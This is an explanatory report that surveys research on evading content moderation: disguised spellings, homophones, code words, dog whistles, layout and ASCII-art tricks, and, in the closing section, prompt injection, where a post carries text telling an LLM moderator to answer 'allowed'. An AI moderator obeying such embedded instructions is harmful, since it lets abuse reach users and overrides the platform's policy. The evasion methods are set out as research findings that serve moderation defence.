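Programs altered the sentences in both of these datasets. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 500 comments that users of the Chinese platform RedNote wrote themselves. Half of the comments in this dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, are offensive and half are harmless, and every comment contains at least one replacement based on sound. In the harmless comments, the replacements are mostly wordplay and typing errors, so these comments test whether a model can tell such spellings from evasion.

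| Model | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 43% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 15% |

These are high miss rates for capable models, but the exact number of misses due to the disguise is unknown because RedNote users did not supply plain versions of their comments. One clue is that QwQ-32B scored an F1 of 0.84 when users had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters, but only 0.59 when they had used other Chinese characters.

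One of the Chinese comments appears to mean "This building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud it sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both took it literally and judged it harmless. Latin letters or numbers in a Chinese sentence make it obvious that the writer has changed something, so the model can try to work out what. A good homophone leaves the sentence looking normal, and the kind of context that helps a model recover "sn4rvel" then supports the wrong reading.

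When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering, its miss rate rose from 56 to 63 per cent. In the building example, it carefully analysed the literal meaning. Adding the comment's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, lowered the miss rate to 50 per cent. Xiao and colleagues had concluded that pinyin worsened performance, but in their results, too, GPT-4o's score on homophones rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741, when it received both the text and the pinyin.

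Posters can also combine these disguises with indirect wording. When Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harder to Defend*, an average of 69 per cent of their Chinese test posts got past seven detectors.

### Misspellings that people write

Attack programs often produce spellings that few or no people use. Le and colleagues had three such programs generate disguised versions of offensive words, then searched for them in real comments. For five common offensive words, 52 per cent of TextBugger's spellings had each been used by at least 50 people on Reddit, but none of DeepWordBug's 31 spellings had. A larger search, covering more than 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments on news sites, found 7 per cent of TextBugger's spellings and less than 0.3 per cent of DeepWordBug's. GPT-4o's good result against DeepWordBug is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle the spellings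 people use on a live platform.

People stretch words ("snaaarvel"), hyphenate them ("snar-vel"), swap in letters that sound the same, or capitalize a shorter word inside a longer one. The result usually sounds like the original, which helps readers understand it. Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such spellings from 18 million sentences by grouping words that sounded alike and differed by only a few characters. They then wrote an attack program, ANTHRO, that tries these spellings in a post until the classifier labels the post differently.

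The ANTHRO attack succeeded on 71 to 82 per cent of posts against BERT and 78 to 93 per cent against RoBERTa, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 50 to 68 per cent against BERT and 38 to 52 per cent against RoBERTa. The gap widened when the researchers removed accents, converted look-alike characters and corrected the spelling before classifying the text. DeepWordBug's success rate fell to 4 per cent or less, but ANTHRO's was still 60 to 65 per cent against BERT and 80 to 91 per cent against RoBERTa. Spelling correctors depend largely on lists of common mistakes, and people keep inventing new ones. Human judges also found that ANTHRO's posts kept the original meaning better than TextBugger's.

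ANTHRO's results depend heavily on its repeated attempts. When Le and colleagues inserted human-written spellings at random, Perspective's score on 200 toxic comments fell only from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of each comment altered, and to 0.82 with half. (They call the score precision, but since every comment was toxic, it presumably means the share caught.) When they combined ANTHRO with TextBugger and let the program choose whichever spelling worked best, the score fell to 0.12. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a database of human-written alterations, draws the same distinction, counting any altered spelling as a perturbation but calling a text adversarial only if it changes a model's verdict.

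Ye and Le (2023) built a test set, *NoisyHate*, from such spellings in real posts on several platforms, and found that the spellings still evaded BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective, which are all older systems. PCR-ToxiCN is a more recent test on human writing, and the newest models tested on it date from early 2025.

Lee and colleagues also collected 144 disguised reviews that Korean users had posted on sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, and asked three small language models to restore the normal spelling. The models' chrF scores on these reviews were between 6 and 16 without special training, and between 22 and 31 after training on KOTOX's program-generated disguises. The trained models scored between 34 and 40 on KOTOX's own test sentences. The program's rules therefore resemble the ways people disguise text, but do not cover all of them.

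Comparable tests of the latest models on English are hard to find. Wang and Song report good HateCheck results for four models from 2026, but researchers wrote the misspelt sentences in that test suite, so a current model could score well on it and still miss a spelling that a group of posters invented last week.

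## Do language models recognise euphemisms and code words?

Language models recognise many code words that are already explained on the public web, but they often miss ones that are new or used only by a small group. They also tend to miss code words more often than misspellings, which still contain part of the original word.

When posters use "teapot" to mean "snarvel", the sentence "Teapots should be driven out of this town" contains only ordinary, correctly spelled words. A moderator can recognise the insult only if its training data included posts that used the code or articles that explained it, or if it can infer the code from context. "Too many teapots at the market today" provides hardly any context.

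Without enough context, models tend to fall back on a word's most common meaning. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports this for "bear", which has another meaning in queer slang. People who use that slang aren't trying to evade anyone, but a poster who uses an everyday word as code takes advantage of the same tendency.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) compared types of disguise in 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two annotators had marked 45 per cent of the posts as containing coded language. With four worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 detected 79.5 per cent of the posts with altered spelling, but only 56.2 per cent of those that gave an existing word or sign a new agreed meaning. Adding descriptions of eleven types of disguise raised these figures to 94.0 and 71.1 per cent. Some posts contained several disguises, so the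 model could flag a post for its spelling and still miss the code word. The model also had to find all coded language, harmless or not, so these figures can't be converted into miss rates for rule-breaking posts.

The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. Without the descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 72 per cent correctly, GPT-5.4 58 per cent and DeepSeek V4 55 per cent. The last two did barely better than answering "not coded" every time, which would have been right for 51 per cent.

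### Twenty false claims in seven disguises

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested how many words a poster has to disguise before a model stops flagging the post. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, such as that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen. Each was 10 to 15 words long, and they confirmed that GPT-4o classed them all as misinformation. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each statement that most influenced its classification. A researcher then disguised these words by hand, starting with the most influential and adding roughly one more at each of five levels.

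The researcher repeated this with seven strategies, which produced 700 altered statements. Two changed a word's spelling, one to a non-word and the other to a different real word (as when users write "corn" for "porn"). The others used abbreviations, emoji, paraphrases, code words and similar-sounding words. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three smaller models judged every statement three times, and the majority verdict counted.

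For each model and strategy, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs between 0 and 1. It gives the share of statements that the model still flags after *d* altered words as

1 / (1 + e^(k(d − x₀)))

where x₀ is the number of altered words at which the model flags exactly half of the statements, and k sets how steeply the share falls around that point. For GPT-4o-mini and code words, x₀ is about 2.7 and k about 1.5. On that curve, 7 per cent of statements pass with one code word and 87 per cent with four. (The actual share with four was 80 per cent.)

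The table gives the halfway points for GPT-4o-mini. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the model had to restore the original words.

| Disguise | Altered words at which half the statements pass | Altered words at which the model restores only half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Spelling changed into another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
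| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Similar-sounding words | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | Not reached |
| Spelling changed into a non-word | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words evaded moderation fastest. Ordinary misspellings hardly worked, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80 per cent of the misspelled statements at the highest level of misspelling. In an appendix to the paper, the point at which half the statements pass is 3.7 code words instead of 2.7, but the lower figure fits better with 80 per cent passing at four.

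Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast reached the halfway point with 1.7 code words, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B took 2.7. That doesn't make them worse moderators, because the test included no true statements, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored best. Replacing three key words with unrelated ones may also leave a sentence with no recognisable false claim.

### Does the need to be understood limit code words?

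Fillies, Robertson and Hancock call the most disguise a message can carry before most of its audience stops understanding most of it the "majority understandable modulation" point. A poster who goes past it gets more posts through, but loses most of the readers. (Confusingly, the paper also uses the name for the point at which most of the models stop detecting the misinformation. With code words, four of the seven had got there by 2.2 words.)

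The poster's problem, as Fillies and colleagues set it out, is to choose the amount of disguise *d* that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

where U is the share of readers who understand the post and D is the probability that the moderator flags it. If either nobody understands the post or the moderator always catches it, the product is zero.

GPT-4o-mini restored a single code word in only 40 per cent of cases. If readers did equally well, a poster using one code word would get past the moderator and be understood about 3 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.40). With four code words, 80 per cent of statements would get past the moderator, but readers who didn't know the code would have almost no chance of understanding them. On these numbers, a poster gains almost nothing by inventing a code to address strangers.

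If readers already know the code, U stays close to 1 however many code words the post contains, and the 80 per cent of statements that pass with four of them all reach people who understand them. The researchers expect communities with shared references or long exposure to a code to tolerate much more disguise, but they didn't test such a community. The limit therefore applies much more to someone spreading false medical claims to the general public than to a drug seller whose customers know what to look for.

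Language models were also the only readers in the study. They counted as understanding a word only if their answer was at least 95 per cent similar to the original, which is a harsh test for paraphrases. A person can understand "unalive" without guessing whether the writer started from "kill" or "die". The table's score for paraphrases therefore probably greatly underestimates human comprehension. (When a program rewrites a whole post so that its hate is only implied, there may be no single original word to restore.) With a newly invented code word, though, a person who doesn't know the code would probably do little better than the model.

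### Old algospeak and dog whistles

Some codes become so widely known that both readers and models learn them. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, gave GPT-4 a list of 69 algospeak terms that other researchers had collected in June 2022. GPT-4 decoded 79.4 per cent of them without any context. It got all 17 misspellings right, but only 5 of the 7 repurposed words and 13 of the 21 emoji. When given an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it decoded 13, raising the total to 98.5 per cent.

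A moderator would have a harder job than GPT-4 had in this test, because the prompts named the type of disguise, for instance by telling the model to consider what a phrase sounded like. The researchers had also revised the prompts until GPT-4 got more than half of each type right. The terms were already old when GPT-4 was tested, and Fillies and Paschke suspect that it had learned some of them from press coverage and would do worse on newer ones.

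Dog whistles are harder to identify. They are phrases that seem harmless to the general public but carry a second, often hateful, meaning for a particular group. Some have long been used in politics, but people also use them to get past moderation. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) found that hateful sentences containing them easily evaded Perspective.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The table shows the accuracy of 62 crowdworkers and of the two best models when given examples in the prompt.

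| Task | GPT-4 | Gemini | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the sentence contains a dog whistle | 87% | 87% | 67% |
| Identify it | 71% | 76% | 49% |
| Explain its meaning | 67% | 74% | 47% |

The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, flagging a sentence because of some other provocative phrase in it. A moderator that relies on such phrases will miss a dog whistle in an otherwise polite sentence. People outside the intended audience can also miss the message. The crowdworkers scored lower even though they could choose their answers from a list.

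GPT-4 did much better once it had the coded meaning. In a second test, the researchers gave it a dog whistle, its definition and a set of about ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the coded sense. When they kept only the verdicts that stayed the same over repeated runs, 96 per cent of the sentences GPT-4 labelled as coded were coded, though it found fewer of the coded sentences. In a later check of 400 examples from Reddit and the US Congress, the figure was 85 per cent. Many of the errors involved people who mentioned the coded meaning to criticise it.

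The two tests used different sentences, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that GPT-4 had more trouble with unfamiliar code words than with telling coded and ordinary meanings apart, which is one reason to give a moderator an up-to-date list of slang.

### Criminal slang on Discord

Lists help less with codes that belong to a single community. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) picked 100 difficult messages from cybercrime-related chats on Discord, a messaging service built around semi-private groups. They asked two open-weight OpenAI models from 2025 and three graduate students to explain what each message meant. Other evaluators compared their answers with reference interpretations that a security expert had reviewed.

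| Material available | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Students (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 33 | 37 | 3 |
| The 20 messages before and after it | 41 | 58 | 5 |
| Full channel history, web searches, dictionaries and a language model | Not tested | Not tested | 63 |

*Answers out of 100 that matched the reference interpretation.*

Nearby messages clearly helped the larger model, but it fully understood only 58 of the 100. It might also benefit from the channel history and web searches that helped the students so much, but the researchers tested those only with people. The students' final score is somewhat inflated because the same three students had agreed on the reference interpretations. Their low scores at the start are poor evidence about human readers in general, since they were interpreting English slang in Japanese and didn't belong to the groups that used it.

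The worst errors came from codes that also made sense literally. In one message, an ordinary food phrase stood for child sexual abuse material, and the model explained it as a remark about food. In another, "djs" meant the Australian department store David Jones, but the model interpreted it as a reference to discounts. Altered spellings sometimes caused less trouble when there was enough context. Okatsu and colleagues chose the messages for their difficulty, so these scores don't indicate how often models misunderstand criminal chat overall. The models also didn't have to decide whether a message broke a rule.

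### Why models learn new codes late

A language model learns most of its vocabulary from text collected before a certain date, known as its knowledge cutoff. Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2025 and a platform uses the model from September 2025 to September 2026. A code word that posters invent in February 2025 could go unrecognised for 19 months, unless the context reveals its meaning or the platform supplies it.

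A model may also fail to recognise a code that predates its training cutoff. If a few hundred posts use "teapot" as an insult and millions use it for kitchenware, the model may barely learn the insulting sense. A code used only in private chats may never enter the training data.

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the Chinese phrase "spring mountain philosophy", which mocks people who scheme against the common interest. The phrase dates from a televised gala in February 2024, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. When given a sentence containing the phrase, the model made up a meaning for it and judged the sentence harmless.

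They also tested moderators on 490 toxic sentences built around such terms and on a separate set of ordinary sentences without them. Some results are below, with the language models listed roughly in order of age.

| Moderator | Toxic sentences with new terms caught | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 6% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 93% |
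| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 92% | 92% |

All the language models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, so a general improvement in moderation is unlikely to explain the rise in the middle column. Newer models' more recent knowledge of the terms is a better explanation, although they may also be better at guessing unfamiliar meanings. Size alone isn't enough, since Qwen2.5-7B did better than GPT-4o. *Slang Context-based Inference Enhancement via Greedy Search-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) found that larger models were no more accurate than smaller ones at interpreting slang. In the Discord study, however, the larger model did better.

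Cui and colleagues included a term only if its toxic meaning could be found on the first page of Google results, so Gemini's 92 per cent was measured on codes that were already public and doesn't apply to every new one. Qwen3-Max also helped choose the terms and write the example sentences, which people then checked. Posters' own sentences might give fewer clues to a term's meaning.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web when a sentence contained a possible new term, and its detection rate rose from 62 to 93 per cent. Much of that gain came from the training itself, since a version trained on the same examples without the search tool reached 88 per cent. But that version often misunderstood the term and flagged the sentence for the wrong reason. Search made more difference on terms the original model hadn't known, raising detection from 85 to 94 per cent. Search can't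 help with a code that nobody has explained in public.

Platforms can also search their own posts for new codes, but this is difficult. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several programs a fifth of the known dog whistles in collections of posts from Reddit, Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and tested whether they could find the rest. Earlier methods scored about 6 out of 100 or lower on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. The researchers' own system, which finds posts similar to those containing known dog whistles and examines them with a language model, scored 2 to 20 points higher. People would still have a lot of results to check, and posters may have switched to another word before the checking is done.

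## What do human reviewers notice that the models miss?

People can easily read some posts that nearly every tested model lets through, because the disguise depends on how the post looks on the screen. Their advantage is much smaller for misspelt English and disappears for code words, which language models often understand better than people outside the group that uses them. Most of the evidence comes from paid survey participants, who work under very different conditions from professional reviewers.

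### How layout gets lost

A person reading a post sees shapes as well as words. Letters stacked in a column can form a word, and a highlighted phrase stands out from the sentences around it. A text model receives only a sequence of tokens, in the order the characters are stored.

Suppose a post has seven lines of 40 characters, and the letters of "snarvel" run down the middle, one to a line. On the screen, each letter is directly above the next, but in the model's input, about 40 characters of other text come between them.

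The model receives some of the layout, since spaces and line breaks have tokens too. But to find the column, it would have to work out how far each letter is from the start of its line, using tokens that vary in length. If the lines wrap automatically to fit the screen, the text contains no line breaks to count from. Bold type, colour and highlighting are separate from the characters, so a platform that sends its moderator plain text may strip them out.

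### Harmful sentences inside five-star reviews

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* has much stronger results for layout than for misspellings, which had little clear effect on most moderators. Yang and colleagues hid short harmful sentences in glowing reviews of hotels, restaurants, films, music and other products. They created 108 layouts by varying how finely they divided each sentence, where they placed the pieces and how they made them stand out.

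The researchers used two rounds of surveys to find the layouts that people could read. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of texts with the same harmful content in different layouts, and chose the one where the harmful content was easier to recognise. The researchers kept the best 21 layouts. In the second, 250 people each read 21 reviews on their smartphones, said whether they had found anything harmful and typed out the words they had noticed.

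The typed answers mattered because people often misjudged how much they had recognised. Some claimed to have found all the harmful content but typed only one or two rude words, while others claimed to have found part of it but typed the whole sentence. After the researchers corrected for this, recognition ranged from 72 to 92 per cent depending on the layout and averaged 80 per cent. People struggled with layouts that replaced letters with blanks, which had some of the lowest scores in the first round. None of them reached the second.

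The researchers then put their 249 test sentences into the most recognisable layout and tested each moderator on them once. They report the results by type of harm (hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults) for ten of their thirteen systems. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the five types.

| Moderator | Plain sentences caught | Sentences caught in the layout |
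|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75–100% | 0–1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75–98% | 0% |
| Enkrypt AI | 65–97% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 45–75% | 0% |

No system caught more than 16.7 per cent of any type, while 92 per cent of participants recognised the hidden content in this layout. The drop is far too large to be explained by sentences the moderators would have missed anyway. When the researchers allowed up to three layouts per sentence, every sentence got past at least one system.

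The comparison gives the human readers some advantages. They knew the study involved harmful language, and every review in the second round contained some. In separate surveys of harmless texts, about 3 per cent of answers wrongly reported harmful content, so people weren't simply saying yes to everything. Even so, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, someone scrolling through a feed may pay less attention than someone told to look for abuse.

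People and moderators also judged mostly different texts. The second round had only 105 reviews, five for each of the 21 layouts, whereas the detection rates are consistent with counts from the full set of 249 sentences. If the five sentences in the top layout were unusually easy to spot, 92 per cent is too high for that layout in general. The 80 per cent average across all layouts is less sensitive to this and is still far above any of the detection rates.

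Part of the effect comes from the harmless review rather than the layout. Mixing harmful text into a review without the highlighted layout got about 70 per cent of it past Perspective, and adding the layout raised that to 99 per cent. In much the same way, padding fooled the classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues tested in 2018. Perspective accepts only text, so highlighting can affect its score only through the extra characters used to produce it. The comparison doesn't cover GPT-4o, so padding may account for a larger or smaller share of its failure.

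Four older classifiers, based on BERT or its relatives, caught 15 to 20 per cent of the sentences in the layout, several times GPT-4o's rate, although they caught only 60 to 69 per cent of the plain ones. They may have done better than GPT-4o here because they rely heavily on individual offensive words, which the layout keeps whole.

The layouts a poster can use depend on the platform. The most recognisable one needs highlighting, which YouTube comments don't support and Reddit shows in grey instead of the study's yellow. But every platform the researchers surveyed supports one or more of the other layouts that at least 80 per cent of people recognised.

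### Words drawn with characters

ASCII art uses typed characters to draw pictures, so rows of dashes and slashes can form a large letter "S". Users of Reddit and the gaming platform Steam already post insults this way. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, turned the practice into a benchmark called ToxASCII. They drew 26 toxic phrases in each of 269 existing fonts and two of their own, for a total of 7,046 test items. One of their own fonts fills the large letters with harmless prose, and the other builds them from the special markers that structure a language model's input.

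The researchers tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and three moderation tools: Perspective, OpenAI's omni-moderation and Llama Guard 3. With the existing fonts, ten of the twelve systems let every toxic phrase through. Llama 3.2 let 43 per cent through, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 let none through.

These two exceptions aren't evidence that the models had deciphered the letters, because Phi-3.5 also flagged nearly all the harmless phrases included as a check. Its F1 score, averaged over toxic and harmless phrases, was 0.34, compared with 0.33 for a moderator that always gives the same answer. Llama 3.2 did only slightly better, at 0.48. In an earlier version of the benchmark, reported in *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024), a Phi-3.5 model let every phrase through. If a model can go from letting everything through to flagging nearly everything,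 the hidden words probably have little effect on its verdict. OpenAI's o1-preview, then the company's newest reasoning model, also let every phrase through in that earlier version.

GPT-4o could recognise most of these phrases in other disguises. In the 2025 tests, it let through 16 per cent of them when misspelt, 4 per cent when written with look-alike characters and none when written with extra spaces between letters. When Berezin and colleagues asked the language models to write out the words in the ASCII art, none got any phrase right. They often answered "hello" or "hello world", perhaps because online examples of ASCII art often contain those words.

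Many of the models could still tell that a post contained ASCII art. GPT-4o did this perfectly with ordinary fonts, so a platform could use it to send such posts to a human reviewer even though it can't read the art itself. But with the prose-filled font, it scored no better than a model that gives the same answer every time. Using screenshots didn't solve the problem in the earlier study, where models that accept images also processed only the small text inside the large letters.

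ToxASCII gives much weaker evidence about human readers than the layout study does. Three people agreed that the 26 phrases were toxic, but they judged the phrases themselves, not the drawings. The researchers chose the fonts for readability and don't report testing whether other people could read the drawings. Some ornate fonts may be hard to read, and a narrow phone screen can wrap the lines and break up the letters. The 100 per cent figure is therefore the looser kind of attack success rate.

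Neither study tested a model from 2026. The newest language models in ToxASCII date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Familiar words and unfamiliar slang

People also cope well when a disguise changes how individual words look. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking symbols or characters and found people "very robust" to these changes, whereas the performance of language software at the time fell by up to 82 per cent. Large language models have since closed much of that gap in English, but they still have trouble with Korean and Chinese disguises that native speakers can read.

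Slang is a different problem, because a reader can see every letter and still not know what the writer means. Professional moderators may be no better prepared for it than anyone else. *Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (2025) tested moderators, parents, young people and four language models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) on 100 expressions used by children born since about 2010. Some can be friendly in one conversation and cruel in another. For instance, "NPC" means a background character in a video game, but children also use it to bully each other.

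According to 404 Media, a technology news site, the moderators scored 72 per cent on the expressions' basic meanings, 45 per cent on their use in context and 38 per cent on recognising harmful uses. The parents scored 68, 42 and 35 per cent, so experience as a moderator seems to have helped very little. The language models did about as well as the parents. Their developers have since replaced all four models with newer generations, which may know more of this slang. In Cui and colleagues' tests, newer models recognised more of the new Chinese terms.

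The table compares these results with the human scores from the Korean, dog-whistle and Discord studies. Each row uses a different measure, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Task | People | Best language model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a harmful sentence in the most readable layout | 92% (paid participants) | 7–12%, depending on the type of harm (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |
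| Restore heavily disguised Korean, score out of 100 | 82 (native speakers) | 53 (GPT-4.1) |
| Say whether a sentence contains a dog whistle | 67% (crowdworkers) | 87% (GPT-4 and Gemini) |
| Explain a difficult message from a cybercrime chat, without context | 3% (graduate students) | 37% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Recognise harmful uses of children's slang | 38% (professional moderators) | About the same as parents, who scored 35% |

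People are better than the models at recognizing familiar words whose appearance has changed. The models do about as well as people, or better, at knowing what unfamiliar words mean, presumably because their training text covers far more communities than any one person belongs to. Someone who belongs to the community in question may well do better than both the models and outside reviewers. The young people in the slang study are an example, though platforms can't hire 13-year-olds as reviewers.

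### Recognising a phrase and judging a post

Reviewers have to understand a disguised word and also decide whether the post breaks a rule, which Neumann and colleagues point out depends on context, time and intention. A column of letters spelling "snarvel" could be an insult, a northerner's joke or part of a complaint about harassment. A survey participant only has to type out the word to succeed in each case, but a reviewer who removes all three posts is probably wrong about two of them.

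Trained people often disagree about such cases. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of its kind, native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet, and they agreed only moderately on what was hateful, though they agreed most on the more extreme forms. The researchers recommend having several people review a post independently, with clear guidelines and training, which would reduce errors but increase the cost of each decision.

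Many comparisons between people and models can't detect human errors because they treat human labels as correct. In *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sort 560 comments by how the writer objected to someone else's post, for example with a threat or an insult. They examined GPT-4's answers more closely and found that it struggled with cultural euphemisms, internet slang and identifying whom or what a comment was attacking. But they used crowdworkers' labels as the answer key, so they counted GPT-4 as wrong whenever it disagreed with the crowdworkers. GPT-4 may well have misunderstood many of the comments, but this method can't measure how many the crowdworkers misunderstood.

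Working conditions also affect what reviewers notice. The participants in Yang and colleagues' second round had 17 to 25 minutes for 31 questions, or about 33 to 48 seconds each, and every review they read had something to find. A reviewer's queue contains far more harmless posts. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, and about half of those were among the 3.2 per cent that the best automated classifiers rated most likely to be hateful. Reviewers who read that 3.2 per cent would therefore find about one hateful tweet in every 22. A tired reviewer who has just passed twenty harmless posts may miss a disguise that a survey participant would notice.

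Professional reviewers also have advantages over survey participants, since they see the same tricks repeatedly and may have more context or a colleague to ask. It is therefore hard to say whether they would recognise more or less than 92 per cent of the sentences in Yang and colleagues' best layout. Public data are hard to find on how long reviewers spend on a disguised post and how often they misjudge one.

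No known study gives the same evasive posts to working moderators and current language models. The layout study used disguised posts but tested paid members of the public. The study of children's slang tested professional moderators, but it used older models and expressions that may not have been meant to evade moderation. A fair comparison would mix disguised posts with many ordinary ones, including harmless posts in the same disguises. It would give both sides the same policy and context, let reviewers work at their normal pace, and count wrongful removals as well as misses. Without such a study, claims that human reviewers catch more or less evasion than language models rest on evidence about other people and other tasks.

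### Posts that reviewers never receive

Human reviewers have a clear advantage over models when a post contains an embedded instruction asking for a favourable verdict. The instruction has no special authority over a person, and a reviewer who notices it may suspect that the poster has something to hide. This protection is weaker if the platform shows reviewers the language model's verdict or summary along with the post, because an instruction that changes the model's output could then influence the reviewer indirectly.

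Language is a more serious limit. A reviewer who doesn't speak Arabic can't recognise an Arabic insult, disguised or plain, and platforms have far too few reviewers for some languages. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review those at the top. With the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported, the system prevented an average of only 24.5 per cent of users' exposure to hate speech across six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result.

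The simulation deliberately assumes a slower review process than platforms probably use, so it may underestimate what the existing staff could do. But on the platform itself, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online five months after the sampled day, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. Most of these tweets were presumably not disguised, so reviewers who were better at recognising hate would have made little difference unless more of the tweets had reached them.

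People still make most of the decisions on some platforms. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators' mental health, cites a 2024 transparency report from X in which automated systems alone handled only 0.25 per cent of the posts flagged for hate speech. But that figure covers only posts that had already been flagged. Any reviewer who opened a hotel review with a hateful sentence hidden in it might spot the sentence easily, but if the software scored the review close to zero, it would probably stay near the bottom of the queue unless a reader reported it.

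## Can a post give instructions to its moderator?

A language-model moderator sometimes obeys an instruction embedded in a post, even though the rule-breaking sentence beside it is plainly visible. In published tests, such instructions have worked most of the time on small open models and between 27 and 92 per cent of the time on larger commercial models. But few of these tests involve moderation, and public tests that use a platform's own moderation prompt are hard to find.

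### How the policy and the post become one text

The platform's software assembles a prompt for each decision. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, give a simple example from their experiments. It describes the task, defines hateful text, asks for one of two labels and then inserts the post, followed by the word "Answer". A prompt for the snarvel example could look like this:

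| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| The policy: no use of "snarvel", and no calls to expel people because of where they come from | The platform |
| The task: read the post below and answer "violates" or "allowed" | The platform |
| The post: "Snarvels should be driven out of this town." | The poster |
| [Text addressed to the moderator, seeking the answer "allowed"] | The poster |
| A cue for the answer | The platform |

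The model receives the left-hand column as a single run of tokens. The right-hand column isn't part of the prompt, so the model has to work out from the text itself which parts come from the platform. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, write the process as

R = g(I ⊕ C)

where I is the platform's instruction, C is the content to be judged, ⊕ means joining the two end to end, g is the model and R is its response. Once the software has joined I and C, nothing outside the text records where one stops and the other starts.

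Many systems do mark the boundary, with labels or with special markers that developers train the model to recognise. But these markers are also tokens in the same sequence. Database software can receive a command and its data separately, so the data can't run as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data. Developers can train the model to rank the user's text below the platform's policy, and Neumann and colleagues explain that lower-ranked text should not override anything above it. The model learns this ranking from examples, so the ranking can fail on text unlike those examples.

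A model chooses its verdict by estimating how likely each label is to come next, given all the text so far. Suppose a post contains an insult and a call for expulsion, and the model gives "violates" a probability of 0.95. The poster might add text to order a different verdict, imitate the end of the task so that a new one seems to begin, or claim that someone in authority has already approved the post. If this text lowers the probability of "violates" below 0.5, the post passes, even though the model has processed the insult and the call for expulsion in full.

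Keyword filters and human reviewers don't have this weakness. Trained classifiers don't either, because they never learned to follow instructions, but the added words might still lower the score a classifier gives the post, as padding does.

### Judges, peer reviewers and recruiters

Much of the evidence on verdicts comes from language models that grade texts, called "LLM-as-a-judge" systems. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with four kinds of embedded instruction, five models and four grading tasks. Average success rates were 50 to 68 per cent against open models, and 27 to 44 per cent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and 2024. The highest rate was 73.8 per cent, achieved against the small model Gemma-3-4B by a program that kept revising its text.

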